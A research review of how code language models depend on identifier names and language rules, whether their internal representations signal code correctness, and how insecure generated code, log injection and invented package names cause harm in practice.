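Again, the meaning of the new names mattered most. But without a description, the function's name is the clearest statement of what the programmer wants, so it is reasonable for a model to follow it. A person finishing a half-written function called `sort_words` would probably make it sort words. The good results with placeholders show that the opening lines were usually enough to continue correctly. A model might also have recognised the problem from those lines, because HumanEval has been public since 2021.

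Names matter less when the code provides the answer. Shen and colleagues found 317 variables whose types follow from nearby code, and renaming them raised or lowered accuracy by at most about 3 points.

*Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) compared models with people on the same programs. The human results came from an earlier study in which 50 computer science students predicted the outputs of short Python and JavaScript functions. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

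| Who answered | Original names | Meaningless names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| All students | 40.5 | 38.7 | 38.0 |
| Beginners | 34.2 | 26.7 | 26.3 |
| Most experienced students | 40.5 | 44.0 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.8 | 64.2 | 51.8 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45.0 | 44.0 | 34.2 |
| CodeLlama-7B-Instruct | 12.4 | 13.2 | 9.6 |

The two strongest models are reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Meaningless names barely affected their scores, so unfamiliar names alone don't confuse them. Misleading names lowered their scores by 11 to 12 points, compared with 8 for beginners and 2.5 for students overall. The most experienced students did better with misleading names, perhaps because they noticed the mismatch and traced the code more carefully. But that group was small, and its score of 55.6% may represent as few as 15 right answers out of 27.

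People also use names, but the students as a group ignored misleading ones more successfully than these small models did. At least for output prediction, the fact that renamed code is unusual doesn't fully explain the models' errors.

### Supplying new rules for the language

*LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, ICML 2026) tests whether models follow the formal rules they are given for a programming language. Its benchmark, PLSemanticsBench, uses a small language similar to C. In the main task, the model gets the rules and a program in the prompt and has to predict the final value of every variable.

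They wrote the rules in two notations. In K, the rule for addition is essentially:

```
I1 + I2 => I1 +Int I2
```

The left side is what the programmer writes, and `+Int` is ordinary addition of whole numbers. To make `+` subtract, the rule only needs `-Int` on the right. The other notation, small-step semantics, divides execution into smaller steps. It writes the same rule as a condition above a line and a conclusion below it, where σ is the current program state:

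```
      v3 = v1 + v2
------------------------
 <v1 + v2, σ>  →  v3
```

In the swapped version of the language, `+` trades meanings with `-`, `*` with `/`, `<` with `>`, `==` with `!=`, and `&&` with `||`. Another version replaces the operators and keywords with characters from the rarely used Caucasian Albanian script. Thimmaiah and colleagues first checked that the models could read the notation, and most of the 11 models matched rules with plain English descriptions almost perfectly.

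These are the percentages of the 162 human-written programs for which some of the models got the whole final state right, with small-step rules:

| Model | No rules | Standard rules | Swapped rules | Unfamiliar symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 31 | 24 | 6 | 8 |
| GPT-4o-mini, reasoning step by step | 68 | 65 | 3 | 27 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 84 | 95 | 3 | 77 |
| QwQ 32B | 93 | 98 | 7 | 86 |
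| o3-mini | 94 | 100 | 63 | 95 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 100 | 79 | 99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93 | 99 | 98 | 100 |

DeepSeek-Qwen 32B was right 77% of the time with symbols it had hardly ever seen, but only 3% of the time with familiar symbols that had new meanings. Most of the difficulty is in overriding the symbols' usual meanings rather than in learning unfamiliar rules. The scoring exaggerates this difficulty, because using an operator's usual meaning even once can make the final state wrong.

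The notation also affected scores. QwQ scored 7% with swapped small-step rules but 71% with swapped K rules. Small-step rules use the same sign for the program's `+` and for mathematical addition, so it might be unclear whether the swap applies to both. However, o3-mini scored higher with small-step rules (63%) than with K (41%).

The swapped rules test whether a model can apply different rules from the ones it learned, so a model can fail them without completing code by syntax alone. For example, a model that answers 8 when `+` subtracts has still worked out what the program would do in the ordinary language. The column without rules is good evidence that the stronger models can follow program behaviour, because Thimmaiah and colleagues had replaced the meaningful variable names in these programs with random strings and GPT-5-mini still scored 100%.

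Gemini 2.5 Pro could do this almost perfectly on short programs, two years after the models in Miceli-Barone and colleagues' test had failed at a single swap. It still had trouble with long programs, scoring 69% with standard small-step rules and 39% with swapped ones on randomly generated programs with a median of about 790 lines. When asked to list every rule and state along the way, no model exceeded 35%, even on the human-written programs. Gemini scored 35% on that task with swapped rules and 32% with standard ones, so the number of steps was its main obstacle.

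### A simpler test, and what it measures

*Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) uses a task that doesn't require a long answer. In Program Executability Prediction (PrEx), the model only has to decide whether a program runs without an error and, if it doesn't, which rule it breaks. The test set has 491 valid programs and five faulty versions of each, or 2,946 programs in all. The errors are a `break` outside a loop, a `continue` outside a loop, division by zero, modulo (remainder) by zero, and the use of an undeclared variable.

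They tested open models with up to 32 billion parameters. These are percentages correct on the human-written programs, with K rules:

| Model | Standard rules | Swapped rules | Unfamiliar symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 70 | 57 | 39 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, step by step | 99 | 81 | 72 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 90 | 75 | 32 |
| Ministral 3 14B, step by step | 99 | 79 | 91 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 99 | 77 | 98 |

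Across all the models, the median drop was 19 points with swapped rules and 32 points with unfamiliar symbols. On PLSemanticsBench, swapped rules caused the larger drop, but the smaller drop here doesn't mean that the models followed the swapped rules better.

Marinov and colleagues changed the symbols in the programs to match the new rules. A division by zero such as `3045 / 0` appears as `3045 * 0`, which looks harmless in ordinary C. The swap does not affect the other four errors, because `break`, `continue`, `%` and variable declarations keep their meanings. Only one program in six has an error that the model must recognise by the new rules. A model that ignored the swap completely could still score about 83%, and the three best models in the table scored 77% to 81%. Marinov and colleagues also report that accuracy on division by zero fell under the swap. The results are therefore consistent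 with these models largely ignoring the swapped rules, despite their respectable average scores.

The scoring is also slightly harsh because answers must cite the correct rule number. In one five-line program, DeepSeek-Qwen 32B correctly identified a modulo by zero but cited rule 24 instead of 23, so its answer counted as wrong.

### Results for newer models

Spiess and colleagues tested three more recent commercial models on CRUXEval, a benchmark in which models predict the outputs of short Python functions. They replaced all the identifiers with common names from popular projects. In separate tests, they restructured the code without affecting its behaviour, gave the functions new inputs, or changed the prompt. All figures are percentages of outputs predicted correctly.

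| What changed | GPT-5 Nano | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.2 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Names | 93.9 | 75.8 | 98.4 |
| Structure of the code | 87.9 | 76.4 | 95.8 |
| Inputs | 96.6 | 79.6 | 99.4 |
| Wording of the prompt | 97.1 | 76.2 | 99.4 |

Gemini 3 Pro barely depended on the names. It also predicted all ten new outputs correctly for 97% of the functions, which it could hardly have done from memory.

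GPT-5.2 lost over 23 points after renaming, but it lost about as much when the functions and inputs were unchanged and a new prompt told it to track types and consider runtime errors. Reliance on names therefore isn't a good explanation for the loss. GPT-5.2 scored about 99% only when the prompt, code and input all matched the published benchmark, which looks like memorization. Spiess and colleagues suggest instead that GPT-5 Nano, a smaller model, may be less prone to overfitting. They traced a small part of the loss with the new prompt to runtime errors that GPT-5.2 wrongly predicted, but the rest remains unexplained.

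The settings may also explain why the smaller GPT-5 Nano did better than GPT-5.2. Spiess and colleagues used each company's default settings and told the models to output only the answer, so it's unclear how much GPT-5.2 reasoned first. It may have answered almost immediately while GPT-5 Nano worked through the code.

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro date from late 2025, and there is less evidence on models from 2026. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) is a case study of Claude Opus 4.6 turning deliberately scrambled code back into readable code. Wrong but plausible names remained in its output. This task differs from predicting what code does, and a model could trace the program correctly and still keep a wrong name.

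### Stepwise reasoning and running the code

Stepwise reasoning helps most when the usual rules apply. It raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 24% to 65% with standard small-step rules, but with swapped rules the score fell from 6% to 3%. Presumably the model carried out more steps correctly but used the usual meanings. On PrEx, stepwise reasoning raised Ministral 3 14B's score from 32% to 91% with unfamiliar symbols, but only from 75% to 79% with swapped ones.

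Le, Nguyen and Nguyen found that the accuracy of their strongest reasoning models collapsed when answer length was tightly limited. On short programs, the best reasoning models have nearly closed the gap, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did with swapped rules. These models also differ from the weaker ones in size and training, so writing out the steps may not fully explain their better results.

Running the code would remove the gap on output prediction, since a Python interpreter gives the same result whatever the variables are called. Haroon and colleagues point out that conventional methods of finding faults also rely on running tests and aren't affected by harmless edits. The models in the renaming and rule-change tests had to answer without running anything. A model completing a line in an editor has the same limitation, because a half-written function usually can't run yet.

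An ordinary interpreter would give the old answer if the language's rules changed. The model would first have to write an interpreter for the new language, as Thimmaiah and colleagues did to get the correct answers for their small-step rules. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) gave five frontier models 80 problems to solve in deliberately odd languages such as Brainfuck, which has only eight instructions. The models scored 0–11%, although the top ones solved all the same problems in Python or JavaScript. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026), the strongest agents got round this kind of difficulty with an approach similar to writing an interpreter. They wrote reusable helper code in a language they knew, which kept track of the details of the unfamiliar one.

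## Whether a model's internals signal that its code is wrong

If a model tracks program behaviour, its internal vectors might show that the program it is about to write won't do what the prompt asks. Correctness depends on behaviour, so such a signal would be evidence that the model represents more than syntax and names. Several teams have predicted failures from internal vectors with some success, but many of their predictions have simpler explanations.

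In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2025), Tahimic and Cheng looked for this signal in Gemma-2-2b, a small general-purpose model from Google.

### Sparse autoencoders

Single neurons are often hard to interpret because they respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, a model represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, nearly at right angles to the others. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that tries to recover those directions from one layer's vectors. If x is a vector from the residual stream, the autoencoder computes:

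- a = JumpReLU(x W_enc + b_enc)
- x̂ = a W_dec + b_dec

The list a has one number for each feature and, in this study, is eight times as long as x. JumpReLU sets every number below a learned threshold to zero. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖a‖₀, where ‖a‖₀ is the number of nonzero entries in a, so the network learns to rebuild x accurately from few features. The matrix W_dec contains each feature's direction, which researchers can use for steering.

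In 2024, Anthropic extracted millions of features from its model Claude 3 Sonnet in this way (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026, *Interpretability without actionability*), and some of them were related to errors in code. Tahimic and Cheng asked whether any feature predicts that a model's own program will fail.

### Choosing the directions

The experiments used MBPP, a set of about 1,000 short Python problems. Each prompt contained a description, three test cases and the comment `# Solution:`. Gemma wrote one program per problem, always choosing the most probable next token, and a program counted as correct if it passed all three tests. Half of the problems were used to find features, a tenth to set thresholds and steering strengths, and the rest to test the results.

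Tahimic and Cheng read the features at the last token of the prompt, before Gemma had written any code. To predict wrong programs, they chose the feature with the largest t-statistic:

t = (μ_wrong − μ_correct) / √(σ²_wrong/N_wrong + σ²_correct/N_correct)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the feature's nonzero activations, and N is the number of programs. Reversing the subtraction gave a feature for correct programs. For steering, they instead chose the feature with the largest difference between the two groups in how often it was active at all.

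The two predicting features had high t-statistics (5.7 and 5.1), but the search covered thousands of features in each of the 26 layers, so a few values above 4 could arise by luck. The steering features were meant to work like switches, but the share of programs on which the best one was active was only 22 percentage points higher for correct programs than for wrong ones.

### An alarm that almost always goes off

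On the test problems, the feature for wrong programs had a precision of 0.703 and a recall of 0.985, for an F1 score of 0.821. Tahimic and Cheng call this reliable and suggest using it to alert developers. The feature for correct programs scored only 0.504, and they conclude that models represent errors but have no matching representation of correctness.

However, Gemma solved only 29.9% of the problems, so 70.1% of its programs were wrong. An alarm that flags every program has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.701:

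F1 = 2 × 0.701 × 1 / (0.701 + 1) ≈ 0.824

That is slightly better than the feature. The published percentages fit a test set of 388 programs, with these counts:

| | Wrong programs | Correct programs |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as wrong | 268 | 113 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 3 |

The alarm missed only 4 wrong programs, but it also flagged 113 of the 116 correct ones. Of the 7 programs it didn't flag, 4 were wrong, so the lack of a flag was weak evidence that a program was correct.

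The feature with the lower F1 score is the more informative one. It scored 0.504, while calling every program correct would score 0.460. By the same reconstruction, it left 123 programs unmarked, and 103 of those (84%) were wrong. Flagging the unmarked programs as wrong would miss most of the wrong programs, but these warnings would be more informative than the other feature's. The difference between the two features' scores, 0.821 and 0.504, mostly reflects how many programs were wrong, so it isn't evidence that Gemma represents errors better than correctness.

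AUROC doesn't depend on the share of wrong programs. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong program gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing gives 0.5. Both features scored about 0.6, so they carry only a little information.

Two further results have the same problem. When Tahimic and Cheng made Gemma choose tokens more randomly, the alarm's F1 rose from 0.821 to 0.986, which they take as a sign that the alarm is robust. But the feature comes from the prompt, so its value can't depend on how randomly Gemma picks tokens afterwards. Programs generated with more randomness presumably failed more often, and if 97% of them failed, flagging every program would also score about 0.986.

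They also report that the feature still detects incorrect code in the instruction-tuned version of Gemma, with an F1 of 0.772. That version solved 38.4% of the problems, so flagging every answer as wrong would score 0.762. The feature may well still work after instruction tuning, but a lead of 0.01 is weak evidence for it.

### The same check on an earlier probe

In *Correctness Assessment of Code Generated by Large Language Models Using Internal Representations*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) trained small neural networks, called probes, to predict whether code was correct from the internal vectors of the five instruction-tuned models that generated it. They used the last layer's vector at the last generated token, so the probes had information from the whole program. In one test, they trained a probe on MBPP and evaluated it on HumanEval. Another test used DevEval, where models write functions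 for existing projects.

The table compares the probe's accuracy with that of always giving the more common answer, which is calculated from the numbers of correct and wrong programs. All figures are percentages.

| Model | HumanEval: common answer | HumanEval: probe | DevEval: common answer | DevEval: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder 1.3B | 53 | 66 | 88 | 86 |
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 79 | 65 | 75 | 75 |
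| CodeLlama 7B | 61 | 69 | 80 | 81 |
| CodeLlama 13B | 59 | 64 | 84 | 81 |
| Magicoder 7B | 73 | 56 | 76 | 77 |

On DevEval, the probe was about as accurate as calling every program wrong. That baseline is calculated from all the programs, so it may be off by a few points for the ones in the test. On HumanEval, the probe was more accurate than always giving the more common answer for three models, and much less accurate for the other two.

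Besides accuracy, Bui and colleagues report an F1 score averaged over correct and wrong programs, which penalises a probe that always gives one answer. For CodeLlama 7B on DevEval, the probe scored 0.79, whereas always answering "wrong" would score about 0.7, so the probe had learned something about which programs fail. The improvement of up to threefold that they claim is relative to DeepSeek Coder 1.3B judging its own code, which is a very weak baseline.

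OpenAI's o4-mini, a stronger model, judged HumanEval programs much more accurately than the probe did. It judged 93% to 97% of them correctly, although it may have seen those problems in training. On DevEval, its accuracy was 70% to 87%, similar to the probe's.

### What the features respond to

Tahimic and Cheng tried to interpret their features by finding the tokens whose logits each direction raises most. For the feature that predicts wrong programs, these included `None`, `NONE` and some foreign words. They interpret this feature as an anomaly detector, and the other as a detector of neat formatting that misclassifies well-formatted wrong code as correct.

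Neither feature can respond to the formatting of Gemma's program, because both are measured before Gemma writes it. The list of tokens also may not show whether the features depend on surface cues or program behaviour, because it shows what each direction pushes the model to write, which may differ from what activates it. A better test would be to collect the prompts that activate each feature most strongly and look for what they have in common. They might, for example, describe problems Gemma often gets wrong.

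### Hard problems or wrong programs?

A probe can predict quite accurately from the prompt alone whether a model's code will be correct. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, trained a linear probe on Qwen3-4B-Instruct's vectors at the last prompt token for 444 programming contest problems. The probe achieved an AUROC of 0.881 in predicting whether the model's first attempt would pass.

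Longer prompts tend to describe harder problems, and prompt length alone scored 0.657. When Di Cicco removed the part of each vector that varied linearly with length, the probe still scored 0.842. This rules out length as the main explanation, but not difficulty. Predicting from the benchmark's easy, medium and hard labels alone would have been a more demanding comparison. Di Cicco also limited each answer to 1,024 tokens, so some failures may have been long solutions cut off by the limit.

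Researchers can separate difficulty from correctness by comparing several programs for the same problem. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) does this with ten programs per problem from each of two models: Qwen3-Coder-30B, a code model, and gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's open-weight model. The table gives AUROC for a linear probe, first over all programs and then only between correct and wrong programs for the same problem.

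| Where the probe reads | Qwen3-Coder, all programs | Qwen3-Coder, same problem | gpt-oss, all programs | gpt-oss, same problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the prompt | 0.891 | 0.514 | 0.720 | 0.524 |
| Last token of the code | 0.895 | 0.620 | 0.864 | 0.781 |

For Qwen3-Coder, access to the finished program barely improved the probe's overall score, so the probe had mostly learned which problems the model fails on. The gpt-oss score of 0.781 is much better evidence that the model's vectors contain information about the particular program. But when Campos and colleagues trained the probe on one programming language and tested it on another, that score fell to 0.623. The problems were the same kind in Python, C++ and Java, so a representation of what programs do should carry over better than this.

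A probe that reads the model's vectors after the model is asked to judge the program also lost much of its advantage in a new language. For gpt-oss, the probe's AUROC over all programs fell from 0.859 to 0.693, about the same as the 0.691 from using the probability the model gives to "Yes". For Qwen3-Coder, it fell from 0.878 to 0.790, still above the 0.755 from the probability of "Yes".

Campos and colleagues also looked for the part of the vector that controls the model's verdict on a program. They copied a six-dimensional part of the vector from one run into another, and trained the choice of dimensions so that the verdict would carry over with it. In some layers of gpt-oss, the verdict changed as intended more than 90% of the time. But a probe on the same six dimensions was barely better than chance at predicting whether the verdict was right in a new language. In Qwen3-Coder, the method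 worked better, averaging an AUROC of 0.728 in new languages against 0.668 for an ordinary probe.

### Who wrote the correct program?

Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025), in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, used pairs of correct and wrong programs to find a "correctness direction" in four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each pair, they subtracted the model's vector for one program from its vector for the other, then found the direction along which these differences varied most. They scored new programs by their position along that direction. This method compares programs for the same task, which doesn't remove every shortcut.

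One task was to add up the odd numbers at even positions in a list. A model-written solution looped over the odd positions instead, and CodeLlama 7B gave this wrong program a higher probability than the correct one. On the BigCodeBench benchmark, the direction picked a correct program from several candidates in 50% to 56% of tasks, compared with 27.5% for random choice and 25% to 41% for the models' stated confidence.

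In the training pairs, however, the correct program was the benchmark's reference solution and the wrong one came from a language model. The direction could therefore partly reflect the code's source rather than its correctness. Choosing candidates by the models' ordinary probabilities gave the correct one only 5% to 6% of the time, far less than chance, as we would expect if models assign higher probability to model-written code.

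When all the candidates were the model's own programs, both this difference and the advantage on BigCodeBench disappeared. For all four models, the direction fitted to that benchmark ranked a correct program first less often than random choice did. Mistral's rate was 1.4%, compared with 3.5% for random choice. The results on HumanEval were mixed. Qwen's success rate rose from 64.5% with random choice to 85.1%, while OpenCoder's fell from 76.9% to 63.6%.

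In a follow-up, *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of authorship by making each wrong program from the reference solution. They introduced one fault, for example by changing `==` to `!=` or deleting a statement, and kept only the altered programs that failed the tests. They then fitted a new direction to the pairs of reference and altered programs.

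| Test of the new direction | BigCodeBench | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| New pairs that differ by one fault | 83.3% | 71.6% |
| Choosing the correct program from four candidates | 19.6% | 47.6% |
| The same choice, with a direction fitted to the original pairs | 56.7% | 52.8% |

The new direction detected inserted faults well, but when used to choose among independent programs on BigCodeBench, it scored below the 25% expected from guessing. Part of the shortfall came from reading the wrong layer. Selecting the layer using BigCodeBench's own candidates raised the score to 32.9%, still far below 56.7%.

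Ribeiro and colleagues then added versions of the faulty programs that had different names and structure but failed in the same way. The results hardly changed, and they conclude that the direction doesn't seem to depend on these surface features. It could still depend on others, since a condition replaced by `True` or a missing line can look odd whatever the variables are called. The mistakes models make when they write a program from scratch, however, may look normal.

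### Reading an error and correcting it

An internal signal of failure would be more useful if changing it could repair the program. Tahimic and Cheng added their best steering direction to Gemma's residual stream at a strength of 29. This fixed 4.04% of the wrong programs (about 11) but broke 14.66% of the correct ones (about 17), so the overall share of correct programs would fall from 29.9% to about 28.4%.

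Some of the repairs were real. In one task, Gemma had to count how often each character occurs in a string, but its program gave every character a count of zero. With steering, it wrote a loop that counted the occurrences. The direction mainly raises the logits of spaces, tabs and comment markers, and those tokens gave little indication that it could produce such a repair.

Tahimic and Cheng suggest steering the model only when its internals signal that the code is wrong, to avoid breaking correct programs. With the current signal, this would protect at most 3 of the 116 correct programs.

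They also deleted the steering direction by changing every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream:

W_new = W − W dᵀd

The product W dᵀd is the part of the matrix's output that lies along d. Deleting it broke 83.6% of the correct programs, compared with 19.0% for an unrelated feature. After the deletion, Gemma produced comments or nothing. The model clearly uses this direction, but may use it to start writing code rather than to distinguish correct code from wrong code. Deleting other features involved in writing Python would be a more informative control than deleting one unrelated feature.

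The direction meant to represent wrong code worked less well. At a strength of 287, it made Gemma repeat the digit 8, and deleting it fixed fewer programs than deleting the unrelated feature.

Steering with the first direction also raised the share of attention on the test cases by 14.6 percentage points. Tahimic and Cheng recommend that prompts emphasise tests over descriptions, but they didn't compare prompts. The tests contain the name of the function Gemma has to write, which could explain some of that attention.

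Steering the instruction-tuned version along the same direction at the same strength fixed 2.93% of the wrong programs, or about 7. The effect is small, but it is better evidence than the alarm's F1 that some of the signal survives the tuning.

A much clearer internal signal doesn't guarantee that errors can be fixed either. Basu and colleagues studied medical messages rather than code, using Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. A probe distinguished dangerous cases from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.982, while the model's answers caught only 45% of the dangerous ones. Their strongest steering corrected 19 of 79 missed cases but made 4 of 65 correct answers wrong. Steering 20 features from a sparse autoencoder changed none of these answers.

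RASteer could repair bracket errors because some heads already promoted the right token, but a model that can't solve a programming problem may have no correct program to strengthen. Di Cicco gave Qwen3-4B its failed code, the error output and up to four more attempts, and it repaired only 20 of 266 programs.

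## How a misunderstood code model can cause harm in use

A model's internals don't yet give users a reliable warning of faulty code, so users have to find the faults in other ways, and any they miss may do damage. In their abstract, Miller and colleagues argue that limited understanding of how code language models use syntactic or semantic knowledge "could lead to unintended harm as they are increasingly used in real life". This concern motivated their study of how CodeLlama closes brackets, but they didn't measure any harm. In their introduction, they warn that novices may use faulty code in critical applications and that code that works may still have security flaws.

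Both dangers would exist even if researchers knew exactly why the model wrote what it did. For ignorance of the mechanism to lead to harm, several things have to happen:

1. The model relies on a cue, such as a familiar name, that usually goes with the right code.
2. In somebody's project, the cue goes with the wrong code.
3. The programmer and the programmer's tools miss the error.
4. The code runs somewhere it can hurt someone.

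Knowing the mechanism would also have to help someone prevent the harm. The renaming experiments show cues failing in the laboratory, but they don't test the later steps.

### Which errors get past the usual checks

A missing bracket is one of the safest mistakes a model can make, because Python refuses to run the file. Other mistakes get further. Suppose a programmer wants a function that formats an entry for a log, the record a program keeps of what has happened:

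```python
def log_line(time: str, msg: str) -> str:
    return f"[{time}] Received: {msg}"
```

Python inserts the two values into the text, so `log_line("09:15", "hello")` returns `[09:15] Received: hello`. An ordinary test would check a few examples like this one.

| Version of the function | Parser | Type checker | Ordinary test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lacks the last quotation mark | Fails | Not reached | Not reached |
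| Returns `len(msg)` | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Inserts `time` twice and omits `msg` | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| As written above | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The version that passes all three checks has a security flaw. Suppose a stranger sends the message `"hello\n[09:16] Received: payment cancelled"`, where `\n` stands for a line break. The log then contains two entries that look equally genuine:

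```
[09:15] Received: hello
[09:16] Received: payment cancelled
```

This is log injection, and an attacker could use it to mislead whoever investigates a break-in. Replacing line breaks in `msg` with a visible symbol would prevent it. A test could reveal the flaw too, but only if its author thought to try a message with a line break.

The flaw is in the program's behaviour, so a model that tracks only grammar and types can't detect it. Tracking behaviour on ordinary messages wouldn't be enough either. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) distinguishes functional correctness, which means giving the intended output for each input, from security correctness, which means protecting properties such as confidentiality when someone attacks the program.

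According to Wysopal, in *Why AI coding is widening the software security gap*, 99.9% of the generated code that Veracode tested was syntactically correct, but only 56% passed its security tests. For log injection, the pass rate was 12%. Veracode sells security testing and so benefits from such findings, but academic researchers have found much the same weakness.

### Code that works but isn't secure

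In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) scored the same programs for function and security. They tested 32 models, the newest from August 2026, on 119 tasks in five programming languages. Each model received the start of a file, with a comment describing the function, and completed the function 100 times. They then ran each program on ordinary tests and on an input designed to exploit a particular weakness.

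The functionality-security gap is the share of programs that pass the ordinary tests minus the share that pass both the ordinary and the security tests. Among the newest flagship models, the gap was smallest for GPT-5.6 Sol, at 13 percentage points, and largest for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 28. Google's results show that better coding doesn't necessarily close the gap. Some of the figures below are calculated from the published ones.

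| Share of programs | Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 69% | 94% |
| Work and resist the attack | About 38% | 66% |
| Work but are insecure | About 31% | 28% |
| Insecure programs among those that work | About 44% | 30% |

The newer model is clearly better on both counts. But a programmer who asks it for one program is nearly as likely as before to get one that works but has a flaw. Many of the older model's programs failed the ordinary tests, which would at least have warned the programmer.

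The prompts, like most in everyday use, didn't mention security, so the models did roughly what the comment asked. Log injection succeeded against most of the working programs from every family of models. In Python, the programs typically wrote the message into the log unchanged, as `log_line` does. Programmers often write log entries this way, which may be why the models do too, but Santos de Moura and colleagues didn't examine the models' internals.

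Programs that check a signed token, a short text that proves who a user is, give the best clue to what the models rely on. A safe program must specify which signing algorithm it accepts. Among the working programs, 73% of those in Go and 71% of those in C were insecure, but only 4% of those in Python. The Python library requires the programmer to name an algorithm before it reads a token, so almost every Python program named one. If the models had reliably understood why this matters, they should have named one in Go as well. They seem to have followed the usual way of calling each library, which is safe only where the library requires an algorithm to be named.

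Further training on code doesn't guarantee safer results. Qwen 3 Coder, a model specialised for code, was clearly the least secure of the three Qwen flagships in six of the 16 riskiest categories of weakness. The next Qwen flagship recovered in all six.

### Names of packages that don't exist

A plausible name can also lead a programmer to download an attacker's code. Programmers install packages, which are ready-made pieces of software, from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. Trying to install one normally produces an error, but anyone can register the unused name and upload malicious code under it, an attack called slopsquatting.

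*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) put roughly 40,000 programming questions to each of five models and checked the packages they named against both package registries. The share of package mentions that were invented ranged from 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini. There were 104 names that all five models invented, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' models.

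Churilov suggests two causes. Tutorials often call a package by an informal name, which models might learn as the real one. Models may also extend naming conventions too far and combine familiar parts into a name nobody has used. More than half of the 104 shared names differ from a registered package by a single edit. This fits the idea that models rely on how names usually look, but Churilov didn't test either explanation inside a model.

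Evidence of actual harm is harder to find. Of 2,282 invented names, 25 appeared in the registries within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. Some of the others may belong to researchers or to people reserving names as a precaution. Churilov's list of shared names was accidentally public for those six months, yet the published names were no more likely to be registered than the others, though the groups were too small to detect anything but a large increase. At least 23 package names that the models suggested had been used for malware in the past. Churilov doesn't report whether any programmer installed a malicious package because a model suggested it.

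A program can check that each package name exists before installing anything, regardless of why the model chose it. *PackMonitor* (2026) blocks invented names while the model is generating them. But a package that exists isn't necessarily safe. In tests of locally run models, *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) found that half of the suspicious names it flagged already belonged to low-quality packages resembling well-known ones. A lookup would have approved all of these, as it would approve any invented name that an attacker had already registered.

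### How much do people rely on the code?

*Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on reliance on code assistants. In its experiment, 44 professional programmers each wrote one Java program with GitHub Copilot, which ran on GPT-4o at the time, and another without it. They knew the researchers would assess security. The harder task was to let an application read a user's Gmail account through OAuth, which grants access without sharing a password.

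| OAuth task | Without Copilot | With Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Working programs | 10 of 22 | 20 of 22 |
| Average time | 62 minutes | 23 minutes |
| Fully secure programs | None | None |
| Programmers who said their program was insecure | 5 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Copilot didn't make individual programs significantly less secure, but it doubled the number that worked, and working programs are much more likely to reach users. The difference in how many programmers recognised the flaws could be due to chance.

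Only two participants deliberately raised security with Copilot. One told it to act as a security expert, but the code it first wrote accepted any certificate, the document a server uses to prove its identity. Copilot could identify the problem, since it added a note advising the programmer to replace that part before real use, but it corrected the code only after the participant asked it to double-check.

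The researchers later added a request for a security review to the end of 38 participants' sessions. Copilot corrected 13 of 14 cases of an outdated or unspecified encryption standard, but only 42% of the programs that failed to check the server's name, and it missed several OAuth flaws altogether. Requesting a security review helps with some mistakes, but the user still needs to know what the model might have missed.

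In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) compared the security of code written by 159 developers, who used either no AI, the free version of Google's Gemini or the paid version. They found no significant difference between the groups, though developers with more programming experience wrote more secure code. They designed the study to detect medium-sized differences, so it could have missed smaller ones. An earlier experiment by Perry and colleagues found that people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to overestimate its security. Together, the studies show that people often fail to notice security flaws, but not that assistants always make code less safe.

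Evidence from real projects is more worrying, but the comparisons are less controlled. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which programmers used coding agents, which are models that can edit files and run commands. In 41% of sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that the programmer kept. Code from these sessions had about 3.8 times as many security warnings per line as code that people wrote themselves. The warnings came from Semgrep, a tool that looks for risky patterns without running the program, so some may be false alarms. People may also give agents different kinds of work than they do themselves.

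The programmers corrected, rejected or interrupted the agent in about half of all turns, and they discarded much of its code. But when the agent wrote almost all the code, they kept a larger share of it. Baumann and colleagues point out that this could mean the code was better or that people examined it less carefully.

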